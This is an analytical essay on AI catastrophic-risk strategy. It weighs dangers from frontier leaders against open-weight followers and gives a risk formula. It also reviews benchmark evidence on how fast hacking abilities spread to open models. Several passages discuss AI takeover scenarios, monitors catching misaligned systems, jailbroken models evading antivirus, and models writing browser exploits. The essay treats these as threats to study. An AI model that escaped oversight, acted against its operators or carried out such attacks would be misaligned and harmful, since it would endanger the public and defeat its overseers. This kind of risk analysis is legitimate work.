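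The LessWrong author found it odd that a rogue system could threaten the species in 2028, yet public models just as capable would not deserve a mention in 2029. Kokotajlo answers that models a year behind are irrelevant during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. If there is no explosion, the lag doesn't protect anyone from them.

A deliberate slowdown by the leaders has a similar effect. It may reduce the risk of losing control inside their laboratories, but it would delay the superintelligent protector while open models kept improving. The world would face AI-assisted bioweapons and attack drones for longer without the help that Kokotajlo counts on. This objection applies only if the slowdown binds the leaders alone. If followers slowed down as well, the abilities available to attackers would also grow more slowly, apart from what people could still get out of models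 already published.

### A follower that overtakes

Amodei's greater fear is of authoritarian states, and he calls it irrelevant whether their models have open weights. He adds that the most dangerous of them might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security ministry. A government seeking permanent military superiority would have an obvious reason not to publish its best system.

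This worry is about who leads, and it belongs with the follower view only because the country in question is currently behind. Still, Amodei's scenario differs from MIRI's because, in his, the government controls the system and uses it as intended.

The fear of being overtaken also supports different policies from the fear of open releases. Amodei would deny China advanced chips and stop developers there from training their models on the outputs of American ones. He expects this to help reduce misuse indirectly. But a government that worried only about being overtaken could welcome open releases from its own companies, which a government worried only about misuse would have to restrict.

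Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted in July that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing the weights of their best models, because a model that could attack anyone's computers would endanger China too. Reuters had reported that the Chinese government was considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities. By November the prediction had not come true. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it claimed to have weakened the model's hacking skills first. If Chinese companies do stop, that will reduce the danger of misuse but not address Amodei's greater fear. The most capable Chinese models would then be private, and outsiders would know less about them.

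### Whether openness helps defenders

The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter organised by Microsoft and dated July 24, see the risks but draw the opposite conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported 25 signatories at launch, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by early August. Microsoft later closed the list at more than 270. The signatories include OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

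Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They also think many outside researchers will find more flaws in an open model than one company's staff will in a closed one, as happened with open-source software.

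Hugging Face is their best example. During the attack by OpenAI's models in July, the company defended itself with the help of GLM-5.2, which had refused nothing in SaferAI's tests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one such attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos considers that overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot, so the same model helps the gang more. He thinks no one should publish dangerous capabilities.

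Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers skilled enough to put a new model to work during an emergency, and most hospitals don't. Giving defenders a model before attackers can get an equivalent would favour them more clearly than giving it to everyone on the same day. Closed models already allow this for a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

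Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control over their own systems. He rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. His main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. A software company can patch a known flaw overnight, but defending a population against such a virus would take years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID vaccines into production.

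### What AI adds for a novice in the laboratory

Whether biology is as lopsided as Amodei fears depends partly on whether AI can help an untrained person do the laboratory work. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI models. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed it, against 6.6% of those without, or roughly four people against five if the groups were about the same size.

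The result counts against claims that AI had already made biological weapons easy for beginners. It fits the argument that Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a biological attack depends on materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, even one that doubled the success rate. Its participants were novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help someone with a biology degree who lacks one skill.

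The models in the trial were also from mid-2025, well over a year older than the current leading models. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. If capabilities can arrive as abruptly as OpenAI's mathematical results suggest, a trial that found no large benefit from 2025 models is a poor guide to what 2027 models could do. If the trial had found a large benefit, developers could not have recalled the open models that provided it.

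### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will spread, and they use this as an argument against trying to stop them. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading was enormously expensive, and was possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they say, since the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. Restrictions might delay the spread by a few months. Maintaining that delay would require governments to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control the movement of researchers, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the effort.

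They would rather spend the money on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For computer security, that means paying people to report flaws and using AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot afford to do it themselves. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work no matter which developer made the attacker's model.

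Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the software that automatically searches programs for flaws. Such tools have outperformed human searchers for years and are free to download, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. They admit that the early internet went through a rougher period, when fifteen-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. A similar period in biology could be far worse, and screening works only where an attacker has to buy something that a supplier can screen. If Amodei is right about widely available materials, much of the biological part of Kapoor and Narayanan's plan fails.

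Resilience also offers little protection against a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Kapoor and Narayanan write about misuse, so they dispute the follower view's policy response more than its premise that dangerous abilities will spread.

Ben Brooks makes a related argument in AI Frontiers that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on evidence that meets some threshold of confidence. He argues that developers who train models to refuse dangerous requests are only one line of defence, because banks can also block suspicious payments, and fertiliser vendors and DNA suppliers can refuse dangerous orders. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable when harms build up gradually, but if a catastrophe came all at once, governments would not have that evidence until it had happened.

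### Concentration as the worse danger

The July 24 signatories also contend that concentration increases the risk, because if a few companies hold all the advanced models, a break-in or hidden flaw at one could affect everyone who depends on it. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a handful of firms.

These are mostly economic complaints, and taken alone they don't outweigh a pandemic. The argument is much stronger when the worry is permanent dominance. Casper, who lists the dangers of open models at length, also says they diffuse power, and that this may be necessary for any good future with AI. Measures against the spread of AI can also concentrate power. Bostrom thinks surviving a technology like the cheap bomb would take extremely effective policing and some form of global governance, which a tyrant could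 also use. Keeping open models out of private hands worldwide might similarly require severe penalties and close surveillance of computers.

It is less clear that open weights protect against dominance. Given Alexander's point about downloaders, open weights spread only the abilities of a few months ago, while the owners of the largest data centres keep the means of building a superintelligence. Brooks accepts that if progress depends on scale, only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models, and that those willing to share them may do so only for a time. Open models from independent developers may still limit what a leader can charge, but stopping a leader that has a superintelligence would be much harder.

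Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and cloud services that people use to run open models, while the leading laboratories lose customers to cheaper open rivals. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that commercial considerations play a large part in the laboratories' warnings, although he thinks many of the fears are genuine. The signatures of OpenAI and Google don't fit the simple view that the leaders want open models banned.

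The proposals differ less than the rhetoric. Brooks would accept outside tests before a frontier release if necessary, Amodei wants to make tests mandatory, and Özcan and colleagues would let developers release a model more openly the better they can demonstrate its safety. They disagree about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would let the release go ahead, whereas Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi rejects attempts to avoid this choice, arguing that a law cannot both guarantee everyone the right to upload any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

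## The assumptions on which the two views part

Two people can agree about how careless each developer is and still disagree about where the danger lies if they expect the first builder's system to provide different amounts of protection. The calculation with ten builders in a row left that protection out.

### A formula for loss of control

The formula below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. Let p be the probability that the leader loses control of the first superintelligence, with catastrophic results. If the leader keeps control, N followers later reach the same level, and each loses control of its system with probability q. Each time a follower loses control, the systems already under control prevent a catastrophe with probability d.

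A follower causes a catastrophe only if it fails and nothing stops the failure, which has probability q(1 − d). All N followers avoid this with probability (1 − q(1 − d))^N. Their part of the risk matters only if the leader has not already failed, so the total is:

Total risk = p + (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − q(1 − d))^N]

If p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and N = 5, there are five followers, each twice as likely to fail as the leader.

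| Chance that a follower's failure is stopped (d) | Risk from the leader | Risk added by followers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

If friendly systems stop no failures, the followers add about six times the leader's risk. If they stop 95% of failures (d = 0.95), the followers add less than half the leader's risk, and the two shares are equal near d = 0.88. So someone who thinks friendly systems would stop half of all failures should hold the follower view, and someone who thinks they would stop 95% should hold the leader view, even if both accept every other number. Comparing the companies' safety practices would not bring them closer to agreement.

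The number of followers also matters. With twenty followers instead of five, the followers together add 0.16 even at d = 0.95, which is again more than the leader adds.

But if p is 0.9, the followers can add at most 0.1, whatever d is. So a person can hold the leader view for either of two unrelated reasons, a high p or a high d. Yudkowsky's reason is a high p. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he allows that if the leading laboratories manage not to destroy the world, "the world ends a year later when other non-coordinating parties jump in". He would still take the extra year, but he is not counting on anyone to stop those parties. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, relies on both reasons. He thinks that nobody can align AI at present, and that a leader who could would have time to prepare a defence. If somebody solved alignment tomorrow, Alexander could keep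 his view, but Yudkowsky would have good reason to worry mainly about followers.

### Whether controlled systems could stop the others

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues for a low d. He supposes that the leaders succeed in making the first very capable systems do what their owners tell them. Such systems then spread, and sooner or later somebody orders one to hide, build automated factories (underground or away from Earth if necessary), make itself more intelligent and attack. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. People have survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but with only nine participants. He thinks they might survive a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

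No follower in Herd's scenario loses control of its AI. For q to cover this scenario, it would have to include the chance that an owner orders the attack, which careful engineering does not reduce.

A commenter on the post objected that if the first attack wins, the first group with a controlled system could use the same advantage to stop everyone else from building one, which people in this debate call a pivotal act. Herd agreed that the abilities are the same but doubted that the right people would use them, because decent people, unlike ruthless ones, hesitate to risk mass destruction. He later added, however, that the first groups would probably attempt it even if it was risky. On his account, d depends on the leaders' willingness to act as well as on their technology, and that willingness is harder to forecast.

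The law may also hold defenders back. otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that a hostile system can break into servers and hire people with stolen money, while a friendly one has to act within its owner's legal powers. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but do little beyond that. A police force generally has to wait for a crime and has no authority abroad. Defenders do have advantages in money, staff and the cooperation of governments. But if success in one domain, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover, strong defences in the others won't prevent it. They conclude that the balance is uncertain, and that people might face an existential threat even after solving alignment.

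The best argument for a high d is about computing power, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes it in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). If intelligence grows with computing power and well-meaning actors have far more computing power than attackers, their systems could predict an attacker's strategy and find responses the attacker never considered. Barak thinks this could favour the defence in many settings, provided the defenders use their advantage wisely. The advantage would help least against the kind of attacker Herd describes, who stays hidden and needs to succeed only once.

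The post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* holds that a friendly AI can hold off hostile ones indefinitely only if it has broadly all of their abilities, including the ability to do the same damage with the same resources. If so, a high d requires building a superintelligence, and somebody has to run the risk p first. A leader that refuses to build one reduces p to zero but probably reduces d to about zero as well. With the other numbers unchanged, the followers' risk is then 0.67, compared with a total risk of 0.14 if the leader goes ahead and d turns out to be 0.95.

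The argument that careful leaders shouldn't stop rests on that comparison, which assumes that the same five followers would get there without the leader, and just as carelessly. The comparison also counts a leader that can stop every rival as a success, which leaves out the fear of permanent dominance.

### Failures that are not independent

Like the calculation with ten builders, the formula assumes that failures are independent. If the five followers always failed or succeeded together, they would add 0.18 with no defence, not 0.61. If their failures also shared a cause with the leader's, the leader's success would make theirs more likely, and they would add less still. Followers would also add less risk if they copied the leader's safety methods. If this cut q from 0.2 to 0.05, they would add 0.20 with no defence.

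Failures with a common cause can also be harder to stop, because they may happen together. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), a paper on how developers could justify the claim that a system is safe, warns that AI systems that misbehave at the same time could overwhelm their overseers, perhaps with no sign beforehand. Five simultaneous failures would be much harder to contain than five failures a year apart.

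Clymer and colleagues discuss a formula of the same form, 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the many AI systems inside one company. They reject it because developers notice failed attempts and react. In their simplest example, a company withdraws all its systems after catching one serious attempt, so a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the company catches one.

The same reasoning applies to followers. Suppose that d is 0.95 and that every government halts development as soon as somebody stops the first failure. With five followers, the halt reduces the risk they add from 0.04 to 0.03. With a hundred, it reduces that risk from 0.57 to about 0.045. People who fear a large number of developers are therefore assuming, among other things, that a near miss would not frighten governments into acting.

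The formula also takes N and q as given. If being ahead accelerates the field, as Amodei concedes, the leader's progress may raise both by bringing in more followers and hurrying them. The formula attributes the resulting risk to the followers, but some of it would not exist without the leader.

The value of p is not fixed either. As AI takes over more of the work of building its successors, Barak expects misalignment to grow or shrink from one generation to the next, because staying exactly constant would be a remarkable coincidence. He is optimistic that enough investment will make it shrink. On this view, a p of 0.1 reflects confidence that misalignment will shrink, and someone who expected it to grow might put p close to 1.

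### The same exercise for misuse

Misuse depends on different quantities from misalignment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has separate functions for the two, because a system can make its user more dangerous without doing much on its own. Both functions are placeholders without numbers, and adding them would require an account of how the two dangers overlap.

The risk of misuse depends on how capable a system is, how many people have access to it, and what share of that access lacks safeguards. The last two factors roughly multiply. Capability works more like a threshold, since a system that cannot help anyone make a pathogen adds nothing to that danger, however many people have it.

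A leader's public model may have an enormous number of users, but safeguards cover nearly all of their access, while all access to a follower's somewhat weaker open-weight model is effectively unprotected. Before the follower's model passes a dangerous threshold, the risk comes from people who trick the leader's model, work for the leader or steal its weights. Afterwards, the risk comes mostly from the follower's model, unless the leader's safeguards fail very often or the follower has found a way to make its own safeguards last.

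The number of people with access matters more for some harms than for others. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that cybercriminals used to lack the skilled labour to tailor attacks to ordinary victims. AI agents can attack thousands of targets and make a profit even if only a few attempts succeed. One gang using a model without safeguards might therefore do as much damage as a hundred gangs did before. In biology, few people want to cause a disaster, so wide access matters mainly because one of them may get it.

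The prospects for defence also differ between these harms. Barak thinks software is insecure in large part because companies earn more from new features than from fixing flaws, and because a small hospital, for example, cannot pay a full-time security team. Cheap AI labour could help with both problems, so he expects AI to favour defenders in the end, although attackers may be quicker to adopt it. He is less sure about biology, where he thinks refusals can allow time for other defences, much as Toner thinks delayed releases can. A person who agrees with him could consistently hold the leader view about hacking and the follower view about pandemics.

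Open releases can also strengthen the defence, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July showed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng writes in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that closed models had failed to help because of their guardrails. An open release therefore adds unprotected access but sometimes also improves the defence, so an estimate of only one effect will mislead.

Progress on alignment may even raise the risk of misuse while lowering the risk of losing control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that aligning every frontier system would remove only one of several independent catastrophic risks, and that learning a takeover was unrealistic might make catastrophic misuse more likely. One plausible reason is that an AI system that reliably obeys is also more useful to a terrorist or a dictator. Someone who grows more hopeful about alignment therefore has two reasons to move towards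 the follower view. The leader accounts for less of the risk of losing control, and misuse becomes a larger part of the total risk.

### The disputed quantities and the evidence on them

| Quantity | Supports the leader view if | Supports the follower view if |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of losing control (p) | high | low |
| Each follower's chance of losing control (q) | no higher than the leader's | much higher than the leader's |
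| Number of followers that reach the same level (N) | small | large |
| Chance that controlled systems stop a failure (d) | high | low |
| Capability of models without safeguards | below the dangerous threshold | above it |
| Number of people with access to such models | small | large |
| Share of access without safeguards | similar for leaders and followers | much larger for followers |

Nobody can observe p or d directly, because no superintelligence exists. Clymer and colleagues suggest a partial substitute for d inside a company. Developers would have an AI system pursue its best strategy for causing harm in a mock environment, and count how often it succeeds and how often the monitors catch it. Researchers could run similar contests between a follower's system and a leader's, though the results would apply only to the systems tested.

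Other evidence is easier to collect. The lag between the frontier and the followers sets the length of Toner's adaptation buffer. Tests of the followers' models show what share of access is unprotected, and give some indication of how careful their developers would be with more powerful ones. The nearest thing to evidence about p is how often the leaders' systems have escaped or acted against instructions, although today's systems are much weaker than the one in the formula. The more the followers depend on the leaders, for example by copying their methods or training on their models' outputs, the more N would shrink if the leaders slowed down.

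## How long it takes for frontier capabilities to spread

In 2026, open-weight models have matched the best closed models after roughly two to seven months. The range is wide because researchers tested different skills and counted the months differently. For hacking, the most detailed source is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July. The research organisation Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into an index of general ability and lists its results for narrower skills in *Open-weight models*. Raschka made his own calculation of general ability on December 3.

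| Source | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | Best open models | about 7 months |
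| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Best open model on each day since January | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on December 3 |

### How the researchers counted

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Someone with technical training but little security experience could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally require an expert with more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February.

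AISI also ran models against a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order across about twenty computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released the previous November. AISI trusts this result less than the one from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks, and a model that gets stuck may lack a particular hacking skill or may be bad at following a long plan.

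Both lags are shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured internally for open models from the first nine months of 2025, so the followers seem to be catching up. But AISI compared them with closed models from February or earlier, and in April the frontier jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match those two. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its own hacking index. After a jump like that, the lag grows even if the followers are improving as fast as before. This may be why Epoch's October figure for the hacking lag was no shorter than the longer of AISI's two July figures, although the tests were different.

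To measure the lag in general ability, Epoch took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and checked how far back one had to go to find a closed frontier model that was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag by this rule was four months. It would have been six if Epoch had required the open model's main estimate to be higher. In April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi was still behind Gemini by the stricter rule, but it may well have caught up by the looser one, since the two models' ranges of uncertainty overlap almost entirely.

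Raschka measured how far an open model lagged by finding the first public closed model to reach its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because a lag counted to the present grows until somebody publishes a better open model. Lags at release therefore look shorter. Since 2024, the flagship open models in his count have been between about two and six months behind at release (Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95), with no obvious trend.

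*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, does find a trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and tests each era's models on that era's benchmarks. At the start of an era, a leading laboratory jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. In each era, open models have matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. Epoch, by contrast, found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months since. Both findings could be right, because the SemiAnalysis paper times the recovery from the largest jumps, while Epoch averages over every day. If followers recover faster but the jumps come more often, the average lag can stay about the same. Three eras are also very few observations from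 which to infer a halving trend.

The true lag may be longer than the published one. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers concentrate harder on the public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI wrote itself and that could not have leaked into training data. Leading laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so these comparisons omit them.

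### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

After one developer reaches a level of AI capability, the cost of reaching it again falls. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown's 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* attributes this to chips that deliver more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. The two gains multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and algorithms need a third as much. The cost of a given result then falls by a factor of 4.2 a year, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $5.7 million in two years and $1.35 million in three.

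Pilz, Heim and Brown use "access effect" for the growth in the number of developers who can afford a given level of capability. The same progress also has a performance effect, since everyone, including the leaders, gets more for their money. In the example, a leader that keeps spending $100 million a year would have the equivalent of nearly 18 times as much computation after two years, and the leaders have been spending more each year. So a capability can spread widely while the leaders stay ahead.

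Both sides can draw on this argument. Developers that spend heavily will probably discover new capabilities first, so Pilz, Heim and Brown want them to test for dangers and share what they learn. The three authors also think governments will need to prepare for dangerous capabilities becoming widely available, either by building defences or by slowing the spread of the worst ones.

Followers can save more through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It costs less than reaching the same level independently but requires a better model to copy from.

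Using a capability also gets cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last figure overstates DeepSeek's price advantage, because V4-Pro got less far. But on the short tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year, which is faster than the couple of years that Helen Toner mentions. The strongest open models are much too large for such a chip, so attackers who want the shortest lag still have to rent or buy more powerful hardware.

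### The adaptation buffer

Toner's argument for using the lag starts from the case for strict nonproliferation. She agrees that AI's progress in coding and science could make enormous attacks much easier, and that enough people want to carry out such attacks that some will try. She also agrees that society cannot reliably stop them and that a single success might kill thousands or millions. Advocates of nonproliferation conclude that the only remedy is to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. Toner rejects this conclusion because the cost of a given capability keeps falling, so the restrictions would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

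She is nearly as critical of open-source advocates who argue that restriction cannot work and stop there. If they are right, the attacks are still coming and somebody has to prepare for them. She proposes doing that in the time between a clear forecast of what attackers will be able to do and the day they can do it.

This adaptation buffer can be longer than the lag between leaders and followers, because it starts when researchers forecast a capability. If they see it coming six months before a leader reaches it, and open models follow five months after the leader, defenders have eleven months. Toner thinks better forecasting could lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, and limited measures, such as keeping new frontier models private and delaying open equivalents, could make it end later. She praises company trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons.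 When OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, she took this to mean that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

Forecasting is currently the weaker of the two. OpenAI's chief scientist expects new abilities at the next levels of his company's measure but cannot say what they will be. If nobody foresees an ability, the buffer is only as long as the lag, or shorter if the leader is slow to notice the ability or to tell anyone.

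Toner suggests that software makers could build the newest models into their defensive tools. For biology, her suggestions include monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch. A lag of four to seven months is enough for some of the software work but far too short for a new vaccine, which Amodei estimates would take years even in the best case.

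Toner admits that the strategy could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several new threats might arrive together while AI disrupts the economy and international politics. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances in that case. She also doesn't extend the argument to loss of control.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues are somewhat more willing to make that extension. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), they define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Measures can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. One of their three examples is loss of control to AI decision-makers. But if institutions gradually hand their decisions to AI, people can notice problems and take some of the decisions back. They may not have that opportunity with a superintelligence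 that acts against its operators and cannot be stopped, which is the case that concerns MIRI.

There is a little evidence on how well defenders use a head start. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large US companies. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post summarising a paper that compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get access. By that comparison, the 13 disclosed about 120% more security flaws than they would have without access, or some 36 extra per company each month. The gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic also chose the companies, which presumably had good security teams, so a hospital would probably have gained much less.

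### A test of the four-to-seven-month lag

AISI's figures yield a prediction that later releases can test. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from models that were already improving quickly. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model should have finished The Last Ones between August and November.

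Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so slightly early. Moonshot launched it on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, less than four months after the Mythos announcement. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the network in one of ten attempts.

Whether that makes Kimi K3 an equivalent depends on how strictly one uses the word. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and the two best closed models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Still, an attacker who can retry without consequences does not need a reliable model. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give about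 a 90% chance of at least one success. The Last Ones allows such retries because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a company with a competent security team, the early failures might well give the attacker away.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. The institutes tested it on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where it scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best US models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. According to the post in Mediafax, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on the same benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. If the scores are comparable, Kimi K3 had not matched either of these April models by July.

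GLM-5.3 came out in August, within the predicted window. The security firm Irregular has tested three successive open models on long attacks. GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in its multi-stage suite and was less reliable than closed models of similar overall ability (Irregular, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much better but had no verified success on Irregular's hardest tests (Irregular, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

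Anthropic went further and claimed that GLM-5.3 was in the same class as Mythos, according to Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (September 30, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the claim needs independent support. Whether Epoch's lag of six to seven months fits this claim depends on the starting date. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch published the figure, gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, close to the Mythos announcement. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, well before the announcement.

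In November the evaluation company Vals AI had two models attack two simulated company networks: a DeepSeek model and a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved partners. OpenAI's model met an average of 81% of the objectives across the two tests and DeepSeek's met 73%, according to The Geek. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, Mediafax reports that OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. If the 81% and 73% are simple averages, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better in the easier scenario, with about 78% against 75%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

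An open model finished the network at about the time AISI's estimate of the lag implied, and by November another was close to a restricted US model on an easy network. Open models were still further behind on long attacks and difficult exploits than the one completed network suggests.

### Whether a lag on benchmarks is a lag in danger

An index of general ability can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind the frontier at release, but it could not produce the most serious kind of exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so any outputs Moonshot collected would have included few examples of them. The accusation is unproven, and hacking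 may instead take longer to learn. If distillation is the reason, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones.

Some developers are now deliberately widening the gap in hacking ability. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, much as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag on general ability is therefore a poor guide to its lag in hacking, which may be much longer.

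A model that trails the frontier can still be good enough for a particular attack. For each of the six Firefox releases from mid-September to late October, Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the public code changes that followed, including security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each time, the model turned those fixes into an attack that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 and, according to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), took the model between 12 and 48 hours. The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch had spent about $100,000, though a better model might succeed.

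For Firefox users, the months between GLM-5.3 and the frontier made no difference, because the model could write an attack in the time it took a published fix to reach their computers. The adaptation buffer may also help attackers, since defenders who use it to find and fix flaws in public code may be showing them where to look. Epoch recommends shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Attackers are already using open models in real attacks, and *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes one case at a European telecom provider.

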